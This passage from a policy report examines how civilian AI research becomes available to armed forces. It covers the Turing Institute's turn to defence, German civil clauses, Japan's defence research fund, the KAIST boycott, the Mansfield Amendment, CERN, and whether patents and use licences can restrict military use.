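Environmental research has survived at the Alan Turing Institute. Its October 2026 advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, lists the institute's main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. Health, which had its own mission a year earlier, is missing. An advertisement is weak evidence that a programme has ended, and some health projects may be continuing on charitable money or at universities. But ten vacancies that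 the institute listed in summer 2026 also suggest a move away from health. Four were in defence and national security, three in fundamental research and none in a health or environment department.

Environmental forecasting probably survived because predicting storms helps a country withstand shocks, which fits the word "resilience". Heart disease research is harder to fit under that heading, regardless of how many people the disease kills.

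It is uncertain how much military capability Britain gains from this work. One of the defence vacancies was for someone to build AI agents that protect old industrial control systems, such as those running power and water supplies, which engineers cannot patch without risking a shutdown. That is civil protection as much as defence. The institute also plans closer work with armed forces and intelligence agencies on sensing and assessing threats. This is much nearer to military capability, but nobody has published enough about it to judge how much it will add.

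Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called a near-exclusive defence focus "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was". He also suspected that the government was using defence as cover for the institute's management problems, which were serious. Staff complained to the charity regulator that the institute's leaders were misusing public funds, and the institute had been cutting jobs and dropping projects before the letter arrived. A popular, well-run institute with several large funders might have bargained harder, so the Turing's case probably overstates how easily a government could redirect others. But it does show that a government can redirect an institute without a new law, a defence budget or a change of premises.

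### A civilian foundation with defence in its founding law

A purpose that Congress or Parliament has written into law ought to be harder to change than one in an institute's strategy. An American minister with Kyle's aims would not have to change the law, though, because it already gives the National Science Foundation (NSF) a defence purpose. The 1950 act that created the NSF charged it with promoting the progress of science, advancing "the national health, prosperity, and welfare" and helping "to secure the national defense". The act also let it support specific defence research at the request of the secretary of defense.

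The NSF has nearly always funded open research and left weapons to the Pentagon. The label "civilian" describes this practice more than the agency's statute, and the practice can change with a new director or a new budget.

The NSF's National AI Research Institutes show how the two sides mix without any change of purpose. The programme began in 2020. Each institute is a group of universities that typically receives about $20 million over five years, and other agencies and companies often share the cost. Most of the government partners are civilian, such as the Department of Agriculture, but a few are not:

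| Institute | Led by | Security partner | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARNI | Columbia University | Pentagon | Links between AI and the study of the brain |
| ACTION | University of California, Santa Barbara | Department of Homeland Security | AI agents that defend computer networks |
| AI-EDGE | Ohio State University | Department of Homeland Security | AI for future wireless networks |
| Athena | Duke University | Department of Homeland Security | AI on devices at the edge of a network |

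The NSF runs the competition under its own scientific review, and the partner agency helps fund a theme that interests it. The researchers can normally publish their findings, so a security agency that takes part influences what they study but gets no private results. Its staff also get to know the researchers and hear about work before it is published. AI-EDGE has closer military ties, since its partners include the research laboratories of the US Army, Navy and Air Force.

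Homeland security is also separate from the armed forces, and research on brains and AI is far from weapons development. These four institutes are weak evidence that the programme feeds military capability, but good evidence that American AI research does not keep "civilian" and "defence" funding separate. The NSF has also shared a programme with DARPA. In 2019 the two sought chips and methods that could learn from a continuous stream of new data. DARPA's call linked this to learning "in the field".

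Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft combines civilian and military research in one organisation. It does applied research, mostly for industry and civilian ministries, but in 2009 it absorbed three institutes that had worked mainly for the defence ministry. The next year one of them, which specialised in recognising objects in images, merged with a Fraunhofer institute for information processing in Karlsruhe to form Fraunhofer IOSB. The new institute analyses images for factories, traffic and the armed forces. The defence ministry provides basic funding for its defence work, while the research ministry and the federal states fund its civilian work.

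This arrangement is more honest than the British one, since anyone can see from the budget that the institute does both civilian and military work. It also does not try to stop knowledge passing between researchers, which is the hardest part of keeping the two separate. Even when the money is kept apart, a researcher who has worked out how to recognise a lorry in a blurred picture for a traffic authority can explain the method to a colleague on a defence project in ten minutes.

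### "Basic research" for the Pentagon

Universities also take defence money directly, usually for basic research. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman studied how the Pentagon asks for such research. They started from 46,175 calls for proposals issued on the US government's grants website between late 2007 and late 2023. The Pentagon issued 9,292 of these, and they kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format.

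The researchers used software to choose which of 7,187 funding calls to read closely, since there were too many to read them all that way. They built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters to find programmes that the Pentagon repeats each year, and sorted passages into 40 themes by the words they shared. They then closely read selected calls, including three long-running programmes of basic research and a set of DARPA calls that mention AI.

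The Pentagon defines basic research as work without specific applications in mind. The calls regularly attach applications anyway:

| Call | The open-ended part | The military part |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, 2024 | "Blue sky" research | A link to long-term national security needs; students trained for the defence workforce |
| Army programme for historically Black colleges | Measuring surroundings with laser pulses | Possible use in aiming field artillery |
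| "Internet of Battlefield Things" | A core programme of basic research | Further money to carry the work into applied research |

A professor can write a proposal to appeal to people who want better artillery and still honestly describe the project as a study of laser sensing. This has been called "moral wiggle room".

They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a funding call, the Pentagon praises a method, names a single obstacle to using it in war, and offers money to remove that obstacle, so each round of funding justifies the next. For example, game theory models "emotionless geniuses", so the Pentagon wants research on ordinary people with emotions.

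One of the DARPA calls they discuss is close in subject to the flood project. In 2010 DARPA wanted a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, after seeing only a few labelled examples. A university group could have done this work for DARPA or for a research council, and the methods section of its paper might have been the same either way.

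The study is good evidence of what the Pentagon asks for but much weaker evidence of what it gets, because it does not follow the grants, the papers or any later weapons. It describes its analysis as indicative, not a survey. It discusses only selected calls, so its examples cannot show what share of basic research calls mention a battlefield.

The study also found that civilian research shapes what the military funds. In 2017 and 2018 some Pentagon funding calls cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind almost all current AI, and several barred applicants from using it. By the early 2020s the calls treated AI as inevitable. The Pentagon had followed universities and companies, which had spent years making deep learning work on photographs, speech and text. One call from 2024 was devoted to generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images that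 dates from 2014.

In 2022, basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development budget. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, so its share was below about 2.5%. The rest of the budget goes mainly to prototypes and working systems, which companies build. The research money is still large by university standards. The Pentagon supplies 42% of research funding at Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the leading computer science schools.

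### Why researchers take the money

According to the paper's acknowledgements, the military partly supported Gururaja's work, though not this study. Gururaja's case suggests that researchers can accept military funding and still criticise the system that provides it.

Most defences of military funding rest on openness. Since 1988, Carnegie Mellon's default rule has been that researchers must be free to publish, and restricted work mostly belongs in separate units. Defenders argue that everyone gains from public results, and that the Pentagon has only paid for a paper that a civilian council might have funded. This is right about the results but overlooks the students, whom the Vannevar Bush fellowship explicitly hopes to train for defence work.

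Some people at the university also distinguish weapons research from other military research. The distinction is generous enough that work on an autonomous vehicle called Crusher does not count as weapons research, because the university itself fitted no weapons to the vehicle.

Others defend the military purpose itself. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has had US Army funding, argues that armed robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers, and that researchers should help make that happen. Researchers who hold this view don't need to defend their work by calling it "basic". The argument depends on an uncertain forecast about the robots, and on armies choosing the restrained version over a cheaper one, but it answers the charge of complicity better than citing the budget category does.

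### What a researcher carries that a paper does not

The sociologist Harry Collins gave the classic demonstration of tacit knowledge in 1974. Several British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had already described in print. Collins found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Everyone who got a laser to work had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and many could not say exactly what they had learned from that contact.

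Publishing AI research passes on more of the capability than publishing laser research does, because a published model runs on any suitable computer. Know-how still matters when somebody has to change the model.

Suppose the flood group tried 40 combinations of settings while training its detector, each taking a day, and four worked well. The paper reports the best one. An engineer at a defence contractor who retrains the model on footage of armoured vehicles finds that the best setting no longer works, and has to search again. If the contractor has hired the student who did the original work, the student remembers which settings made a difference and which never did, and can skip 30 of the 40 trials. With one machine, that saves a month. (The numbers are invented.)

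The student also brings habits that are harder to measure, such as noticing early that a training run has gone wrong or distrusting a test score that looks too good. These habits apply to later models too, which makes the student worth more to the contractor than any file. But specific know-how ages quickly because the field changes its methods every few years, though general skill probably lasts longer. Software can also now run many of the searches that once required a patient student.

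### Where AI graduates go

Most people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada go to work for companies, according to a survey of computing departments used in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. In 2011, about 41% went to industry and 42% to universities. By 2022, about 71% went to industry and 20% to universities. Less than 1% went to government in 2021. These figures stop before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

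The survey does not show how many graduates join defence companies, the number that matters most here, because it counts both Lockheed Martin and Google as industry. It also records only first jobs, so it misses the move when a researcher leaves a technology company for a drone maker after three years. The data would look the same whether 2% or 15% of graduates joined defence companies, and nobody seems to publish a reliable count for AI.

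Many researchers may also enter military work without changing jobs, so counting job changes would miss them. OpenAI's rules barred military use of its models until January 2024, and in June 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Someone who joined in 2022 after a doctorate funded by a research council now works for a defence supplier. Similarly, a health researcher at the Turing found that defence had become the institute's main business.

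Evidence on attitudes is a little better but also dated. In the survey where 58% of machine-learning researchers strongly opposed others' work on lethal autonomous weapons, there was far less opposition to work on logistics. In 2020 CSET surveyed a small sample of AI professionals at American companies about Pentagon-funded projects. Most were positive or neutral, and more were willing to work on them when the purpose was humanitarian. The two results are consistent, because the strong opposition was to lethal weapons and CSET's questions were about Pentagon work in general. CSET's survey predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, which may have made defence work more respectable, especially in Europe.

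When individuals or research groups refuse military work, it matters to an army only if too few willing people are left to do it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let its contract lapse. Maven is now a central project for Palantir, a company that seeks out military work.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, left Carnegie Mellon for Canada in 1987, partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding, which then paid for most American AI research. Canadian civilian money supported his work for years. The Pentagon now requests deep learning in its calls for proposals, and Ukrainian drones use it for guidance. Hinton avoided working for the Pentagon by moving, but this did not keep the Pentagon from using the results of his research.

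### Could a rule limit such moves?

Governments sometimes control where researchers work, but nearly always to keep them from foreign rivals or to bring them into defence. Since October 2022, American rules have restricted US citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China, and some left their jobs at Chinese companies as a result. The US SMART programme pays for students' degrees in return for a period of work in Pentagon laboratories.

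A ban on joining one's own country's defence industry would be harder to justify and apply. Germany's constitution protects the free choice of occupation, and a research council could hardly show that a former student endangers the public by working for a legal employer under contract to the same government. The ban would also need a definition of military work, which would be easy to apply to a missile designer but almost impossible to apply to an engineer whose cloud software serves both hospitals and the Air Force.

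A voluntary scheme modelled on SMART would avoid the constitutional problem. A research council could offer doctoral students an extra £10,000 a year for three years if they promised to stay out of defence work for five, and reclaim the £30,000 if they broke the promise. But a defence company that paid £15,000 a year more than a civilian employer would cover the repayment in two years. The scheme would mostly attract students who did not intend to join such a company, and so would pay them for what they already planned to do.

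Pay and working conditions will probably matter more. A research council that wants its graduates to stay in civilian research can fund more permanent posts. Figures on where graduates go suggest companies are its main competitor, and the defence sector will become another if its budgets grow while civilian ones shrink.

Institutes could also write employment contracts that give staff some protection when an institute's purpose changes. Researchers who joined for civilian work could finish their project, move to another civilian team or leave with compensation. The Turing's published commitments in 2025 included no such right. It would have cost little, since it would have applied only to existing staff, and the government could still have hired others for the new work.

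## What happened where universities and legislators refused

The Alan Turing Institute agreed to expand its defence work within weeks. Universities elsewhere have promised to do no military work, and legislators have restricted it by law. The most important question about these refusals is whether the armed forces ended up with less research or got the same work from someone else.

There is little evidence of what armed forces lost through refusals, because they do not publish lists of the projects they failed to get. A good test would compare two similar groups of universities, only one of which refused, and track what the army obtained from each. Nobody seems to have done this in any of the countries discussed here. It is easier to see how a refusal affected the institution and whether it changed how much research stayed open to everyone.

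### What a German civil clause does

A civil clause is usually a sentence or two in a university's constitution. Until July 2026, Paderborn University's clause committed research, teaching, study and knowledge transfer exclusively to "civilian and peaceful purposes", as quoted in *Civil Clause*, a guide by its student government, AStA Paderborn.

The oldest clause dates from 1946, when the Allies banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin because its predecessor had helped develop the V2 rocket. Few institutions followed for decades. According to the guide, 12 universities had a clause in 2009 and more than 70 have one now. Klaus Boehnke, a social scientist quoted in Times Higher Education's *Cyber agency puts German universities' pacifism dilemma in focus* (2018), found that close to 50 adopted one between 2011 and 2015. Student unions did most of the campaigning. Their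 case got stronger in 2013, when it emerged that German universities had taken more than $10 million from the Pentagon since 2010. One of the projects, a study of desert locusts, was ultimately meant to improve drones.

Paderborn's old clause restricted the purpose of research but did not mention partners. The student guide says that universities with a clause also sign no contracts with the military or defence companies. If the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, had offered the flood group money to map flooded villages, someone at the university would have had to decide whether that was a civilian purpose.

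It is often unclear who would enforce a university's civil clause. Boehnke says clauses exist only "on paper" unless outsiders call out researchers who take defence money. In autumn 2026 Zivile Universität Kassel, a staff campaign at the University of Kassel, asked for an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university, which suggests that no such body was enforcing Kassel's clause. Germany's main research organisations have encouraged institutions to set up ethics commissions since 2014, but only to advise researchers.

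A clause in state law is harder for a university to ignore, but such clauses have become rarer. Boehnke counted five states with one in 2018. A later working paper from the trade union ver.di cites a count of two, Bremen and Thuringia. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, dropped its rule in 2019. The federal research ministry declared in 2020 that it supported only civilian research, but according to *Science for Peace*, it has moved away from that commitment under the current coalition agreement.

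### Bavaria bans the clauses

Bavaria went furthest in the other direction, with a state law that took effect in August 2024. It directed universities to work with the Bundeswehr and banned civil clauses. A trade union and many individuals challenged the law through a procedure that lets anyone contest a Bavarian law for violating fundamental rights. The Bavarian Constitutional Court partly upheld their challenge on 3 March 2026.

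| Part of the 2024 law | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr | Stands | It is general university policy, with no specific link to defending the country |
| They must cooperate if the state's science ministry decides, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security requires it | Void | Only the federal parliament can legislate on defence |
| Results may also serve the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies, and civil clauses are not allowed | Stands | The claimants did not plausibly show that it could violate a fundamental right |

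The court dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible, so the student guide from Paderborn goes too far when it reports that the court ruled that states may ban them. The claimants had argued that academic freedom includes choosing to exclude military partners, but a university can invoke academic freedom against the state, not against its own researchers. The judges replied that a ban gives individual researchers more freedom, because the university can no longer restrict what they work on, and that anyone who wants to do only civilian research still can.

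The ban does affect the universities' right to govern themselves, but the court held that only a university could bring that complaint, and none was among the claimants. It also left open whether universities have an enforceable right to self-government. A Bavarian university could therefore still sue, though it would have to rely on self-government, because the court has largely ruled out the argument from academic freedom. The ruling applies Bavaria's constitution, so it does not settle the question for other states.

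The court struck down compulsory cooperation on narrow grounds too. Bavaria had legislated on a subject that belongs to the federal parliament, and the law violated academic freedom for that reason. The judges left open whether the federal parliament could compel universities to help the army, though any such law would have to respect the freedom of research in Germany's federal constitution.

The rule on military use of results is also milder than it looks. The court reads it as preventing a university from using a civil clause to stop the owner of the rights to an invention from putting it to military use. It does not give the Bundeswehr a right to use a laboratory's work. The state government argued that universities may still name non-military research as their main focus, as long as they do not ban military research.

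Few if any Bavarian universities seem to have had a civil clause when the state banned them, so the law's main effect is to prevent new ones. It removes the option of collective refusal, which can delay an army much more than individual refusals can.

### Kassel and Paderborn loosen their own rules

Other universities are changing their clauses themselves. In July 2026 Paderborn's Senate replaced its commitment with a statement that the university contributes to a peaceful and democratic society. In its *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel*, the student parliament called this abolition in all but name. The student guide attributes the change to pressure from the security debate, advice from a national science council and a planned state law that favours defence research. It also mentions the risk of losing access to government money for dual-use projects.

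Kassel's Senate followed on 4 November (dpa-AFX, *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, 2026). According to Hog's *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (2026), the new wording no longer explicitly excludes military research. It encourages researchers to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses. This effectively leaves the decision to each researcher, which FONAS, the association of disarmament researchers, wanted civil clauses to prevent.

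Many students and staff opposed the decision. According to GEW Hessen, the state branch of an education union, more than 80% of those who voted in a student referendum wanted to keep the old clause, and a staff petition collected 876 signatures. Professors are a minority in the university but hold an absolute majority in its Senate. One senator, the engineer Stephan Theobald, defended the change in the university's podcast, *Zivilklausel*, where he discussed academic freedom and university autonomy. Autonomy is an awkward argument for opponents of civil clauses, though, because Bavaria has taken it away from universities that want such a clause.

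Some German universities are keeping their civil clauses. ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026) reported in July that four universities in Hesse had one and only Kassel was considering changing it. The Academy of Media Arts in Cologne adopted one as recently as 2024. But defence companies are pressing for change. The technology chief of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest defence company, has called the civil clause "a relic of the past", according to The Japan Times.

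It is too early to tell whether the Bundeswehr gains anything from the changes at Kassel and Paderborn. Comparing the number of new defence contracts at the two universities over the next few years with the number at universities that kept their clauses would give the first decent evidence of what a clause prevents.

### Did the work move to Fraunhofer?

Critics say civil clauses only send defence money elsewhere. In 2018 Carlo Masala, who teaches at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, predicted that the applied-research institutes of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft would collect the money that civilian universities refused. He joked that he liked civil clauses because "my competitors are out". The government had founded an internet security centre at his university in 2017. In *Turning point?*, an analysis for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats,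 Rieck also argues that the clauses weaken universities in their competition with outside institutes, but considers underfunding by the states a far greater problem.

The critics are probably right that the Bundeswehr finds other researchers when universities refuse. But civil clauses cannot be why most of the work moved, because the defence ministry has paid for research at Fraunhofer since the mid-1950s and most clauses date from after 2010. Rieck also points out that military research in Germany has lost much of its importance since 1990, so universities would have had fewer contracts to refuse anyway. Showing a shift would require figures on defence funding at universities and at Fraunhofer before and after the clauses spread, and nobody seems to have published figures that separate out AI.

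Even if every contract finds a taker, the army may lose something, because it has fewer groups to choose from. Suppose the quality of bids for a project is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The average quality of the best of n bids is then

100 × n / (n + 1).

With ten bidders, the best bid scores about 91 on average. If civil clauses keep five of them away, it scores about 83. The army still gets its software, though a slightly worse version. The loss grows as the number of bidders falls, and with only two left the best bid would score 67. These figures hold only if the universities are no better than the institutes. In a narrow speciality where only one university group has the skill, the loss could be much larger.

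Refusing defence contracts may make research less open, the opposite of what supporters want. Universities that refuse avoid the secrecy that often comes with these contracts, but if a defence institute does the same project instead, the results are more likely to stay secret. Other researchers may then learn less than if a university had done the project on condition that it could publish.

Belgium could provide a better comparison than Germany. Flanders effectively barred public funding for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s until 2018, when it began to allow such funding except for offensive weapons. Wallonia supports such research. Nobody appears to have compared what the Belgian armed forces got from each region, and a fair comparison would be hard because Wallonia is also home to large arms companies such as FN Herstal.

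### Japan's refusal, in numbers

Unlike Germany, Japan has a yearly count of how many university teams applied for defence money. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, vowed in 1950 never to take part in research for war and repeated the vow in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry opened its first fund that pays universities directly for research. The Council responded in March 2017 with a statement that reaffirmed its vows, criticised the fund for letting the government intervene too much in research, and asked for more civilian funding instead. It also suggested that universities review applications for defence money themselves. The statement was not binding, but some universities acted on it. In 2018 Hokkaido University withdrew from a project the fund was already paying for, which aimed to reduce the drag on ships' hulls.

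The fund pays for basic research that might later help defence, with grants of up to ¥2 billion over five years. The table combines the budgets in the defence ministry's overview of the fund with its annual counts of applications. "Universities" includes technical colleges and research institutes that universities share.

| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | All applications | From universities |
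|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 109 | 58 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 44 | 23 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 104 | 22 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 73 | 12 |
| 2019 (first call) | 10.1 | 57 | 9 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 120 | 9 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 91 | 12 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 102 | 11 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 119 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 203 | 44 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 340 | 123 |

The Science Council's statement caused at most part of the fall in university applications from 58 to 9, because the largest drop came in 2016, before the statement. Applications from companies and public institutes also fell by about 60% that year, so the drop was not specific to universities. A more likely reason for it is that the fund had accepted only 9 of 109 applications in its first year, as reported by Asonuma (2015), an official at the ministry's procurement agency.

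The Council's influence is visible in the 2017 applications. The budget grew eighteenfold that year, and applications from companies and public institutes rose from 21 to 82, while those from universities fell from 23 to 22. If university applications had grown at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 90 (23 × 82/21). The shortfall of nearly 70 is the best available estimate of how many applications the statement and the debate around it deterred that year. It is probably too high, because the new budget paid for large projects that suited companies better.

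Universities later became more willing to apply. Their applications rose from 11 in 2022 to 123 in 2025, 36% of the total, according to the ministry's notice on the 2025 applications. Applications from everyone else rose about 2.4 times. The fund's budget had barely changed, so it cannot explain the increase. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and tight university budgets probably mattered more. In July 2022 the Council told the government that it was no longer practical to divide advanced research simply into dual-use and other kinds, although it did not withdraw the 2017 statement.

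Fewer university applications probably did the Self-Defense Forces little harm in the fund's first eight years. Companies and public institutes sent in several times as many proposals as universities did, so the money did not go unspent for lack of applicants. The ministry also seemed unsure what it was getting from the research it funded. In a 2023 review of the fund, its procurement agency asked whether anyone was considering defence uses for the finished projects. The reply was that project officers report on the prospects and pass the results round the agency's departments to encourage their use. This suggests the ministry was still looking for military uses for the research. Any harm might have shown up later, as most benefits of basic research do.

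Refusing the money did little to make research more open. The ministry's terms allow grant holders to publish their results, so a funded paper would have been as public as any other, and outside experts choose the projects. Refusing did keep universities at a distance from the ministry, which was the Council's main concern.

AI is now prominent in the ministry's draft list of the fund's research themes for 2026. Basic research on AI and its uses is the first of 23 entries, and the control of several unmanned vehicles is the fourth. Unlike in 2017, Japanese universities seem likely to compete for the money in large numbers.

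### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading technical universities, opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The centre's subjects included command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, pilot training, and object tracking and recognition. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous weapons.

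On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of all collaboration with KAIST. They would not visit, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left the United States decades earlier partly to avoid Pentagon money. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university did not intend to build such weapons and would not do so. The researchers called off the boycott within a week.

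Supporters of boycotts can fairly point out that a few dozen people with no legal power got a public commitment from a major university in days. They succeeded because KAIST wanted to be part of international AI research and because the promise required little of it. By its own account, the university gave up something it had never planned to do. It kept the centre, the arms company as a partner and the listed research topics, including object tracking, which is most of what a guided weapon needs from computer vision.

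There is no sign that the South Korean armed forces lost anything. Outsiders cannot know whether the centre would otherwise have eventually worked on weapons that choose their own targets, and the agreement gave the boycotters no right to inspect its work. Even if the promise stopped such a project, Hanwha could have done it in its own laboratories. The boycott also did not change how public the centre's results were. Its clearest effect was that the university now had a stated limit that critics could hold it to.

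### The Mansfield Amendment

In the United States, Congress tried to separate military from civilian research by restricting what the Pentagon could fund. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought the Pentagon paid for too much university science that had nothing to do with defence. His amendment to the 1969 military authorisation act barred it from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield did not want to cut basic research and expected the National Science Foundation to take it over.

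This purpose test required the Pentagon to reject projects whose aim was not military enough, the reverse of Horizon Europe's rule against projects with a military aim. It is just as easy to satisfy on paper. A researcher who wanted to keep Pentagon money had to describe a military use, and the calls for proposals that Widder, Gururaja and Suchman studied show that doing so can leave the research itself almost unchanged. The Pentagon's own review found that only a few percent of its projects failed the test. A year later Congress relaxed the wording, so that a "potential" relationship to a military function was enough if the secretary of defense thought it existed.

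The amendment changed the general funding climate more than the list of funded projects. ARPA, the Pentagon agency later renamed DARPA, had paid for most American AI research in the 1960s, often through broad grants that let leading laboratories choose their own problems. In the 1970s it wanted defined projects with military uses. The AI group at SRI, a research institute in California, had worked for years on Shakey, a robot that planned its own route through a set of rooms. ARPA stopped paying for Shakey in 1972, and a few years later members of the group were building a program that answered questions in English about the positions and readiness of naval ships.

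The Mansfield Amendment explains at most part of the shortage of money for AI in the mid-1970s, although histories of the field often blame it. ARPA began a large five-year programme on speech understanding in 1971, after the amendment passed. Its enthusiasm faded when several projects disappointed, and from 1975 a new director, George Heilmeier, insisted on practical results. The budget was also under pressure after the Vietnam War. Any of these might have led to the same cuts without the amendment.

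The amendment and the Pentagon's wider retreat from universities seem to have hurt the armed forces in the long run. Gross, Sampat and Zhang's study of Pentagon funding found that defence patents drawing on science eventually declined in the fields most dependent on that funding. This is the only case here in which anyone has measured the effect on military technology, but it concerns a funder leaving universities rather than universities refusing a funder. The study also covers the whole withdrawal, including campus protests and budget cuts, so it does not isolate the amendment's effect.

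AI research became, if anything, more closely tied to the military. Researchers who moved to NSF grants could work on what they liked and publish it, and the Pentagon could read the results, while those who stayed with DARPA had to work closer to military needs. By 1983 DARPA was planning a large programme around a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Forcing a defence funder to focus more on military work is a poor way to keep universities from deliberately contributing to weapons unless civilian money replaces the funding it drops.

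### CERN's treaty

CERN's refusal is the hardest to reverse. Under one article of its founding convention, in force since 1954, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. A university senate can rewrite a civil clause, as Kassel's did, but every member state must accept an amendment to CERN's convention.

CERN's ban on military work has probably helped it attract foreign partners, as John Ellis argues, but the ban's effect on the partners' armies is impossible to measure. Nobody knows what CERN would have done for those armies without the ban, and the member states that wanted nuclear weapons built them elsewhere. France, for example, does its military work in a separate division of its atomic energy commission.

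CERN's duty to publish also lets armies use what it produces. The best-known example is the World Wide Web, which CERN put in the public domain in 1993. A more recent example, hls4ml, is closer to weapons. CERN's detectors produce far more data than anyone can store, so software has to decide within microseconds which collisions to keep. Physicists at CERN, Fermilab and several universities therefore developed hls4ml, a free tool that turns a trained neural network into a design for a small, fast, reprogrammable chip. An engineer who wants an object detector to run quickly on a drone has a similar problem and can download the same tool.

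The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, CERN's counterpart in Russia, declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", according to *Science for Peace*. It is hard to see how the institute could enforce this restriction against anyone who reads its papers. CERN can keep the narrower promise in its convention, which covers what the organisation does but not how readers use its results.

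CERN's ban on military work and its duty to publish suit particle physics, where turning a result into a weapon would usually take years of other people's work. They would suit AI less well. Some politicians and researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory with its own large computers. If that laboratory copied CERN's convention word for word, its staff would do no military work, but it would have to release what it made, which might include a trained model that military engineers could start adapting the same day.

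## Whether licences, patents and contracts can limit military use

A laboratory that has to publish its models could still attach conditions to them. Some people would leave research free and restrict only how others use the results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to do this by regulating weapons, but researchers and funders also have their own legal tools.

There are good reasons to restrict use. Under a purpose test such as the EU's, reviewers have to guess at uses years ahead, whereas a use restriction applies to what someone is already doing. It can also be much more precise. The flood group could let armies use its model to find survivors or landmines but forbid them to use it to choose targets, without turning away a foreign student or holding back a paper.

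Anyone who wants to enforce such a ban faces three separate obstacles:

- *No right to sue.* The law may already permit the use, or the user may be beyond the reach of any court that would hear the case.
- *No way to detect the use.* Armies rarely explain what is inside their software.
- *A state that can override the terms.* A government can change the law, put pressure on the supplier or buy elsewhere.

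### Patents and the government's own licence

Until 1980, US agencies often kept the patents on inventions they had paid for. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year let universities and companies own them. In return the government keeps a free and irrevocable licence "to practice or have practiced for or on behalf of the United States" any invention it funded.

The licence belongs to the United States, not to the agency that made the grant. Suppose the flood group works at an American university, has a grant from the NSF and patents a way of recognising half-hidden objects. The Pentagon can use the method without asking or paying. It can also hire a contractor to build the method into a drone, because the words "have practiced" cover work that others do for the government. Neither the university nor the NSF can block this. An American civilian funder that wanted to forbid military use of inventions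 it funds would need Congress to change the act. The act's "march-in" power would not help, because it lets an agency widen an invention's use by making the owner license it to more companies.

The government's licence covers only the patented invention, so it does not entitle the Pentagon to the group's images, unpublished code or advice. It also does not cover a company that sells the same drone to civilian customers or, on its own account, to a foreign army. The university could refuse that company a licence, or grant one that excludes weapons.

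Doing without federal money would not help much. Under another US law, the owner of any patent can claim reasonable compensation when the government or its contractors use the invention, but cannot get a court order to stop them. Britain has a similar rule, called Crown use, and German authorities can order the use of a patented invention in the interest of national security. Patents are even weaker against a rival's army, because they apply only in the countries that grant them and the owner must publicly disclose how the invention works.

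Funders can keep some control over results if the law allows it. Participants in Horizon Europe own what they invent, but the European Commission can object if they transfer an invention, or license it exclusively, to certain companies outside the EU. This power is aimed at foreign buyers and does not stop a European army from using the inventions.

### Licences that ban listed uses

AI groups publish code and models more often than they patent them, so download licences matter more than patents. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) made an early case for licences that let developers ban uses they object to, arguing that this would make responsible use legally enforceable. The best-known family of such licences is the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to include the list.

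These licences spread quickly. In late September 2022, 0.54% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had an OpenRAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found that RAIL had become the second most common type of licence in its data. It also compared 77 clauses from seven licences. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but fewer covered military use.

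The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects bans on military use because its definition forbids licences from excluding any person, group or field of activity. One reason for this rule is that a program may combine fifty components by different authors, and nobody could safely use it if each came with its own list of forbidden purposes. Another is that a rule allowing authors to exclude armies would also allow them to exclude abortion clinics or trade unions. The organisation's 2024 definition of open-source AI likewise requires that anyone can use a system for any purpose. A funder that requires open-source release therefore cannot also require a ban on military use.

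The US government reserves the right to use, without payment, copyrighted work produced under its grants, such as software, for federal purposes, including defence. If an NSF-funded group banned military use in its licence, the ban would bind a drone company working for private customers, but the Pentagon could probably ignore it.

Developers of publicly funded models have mostly not tried to ban military use:

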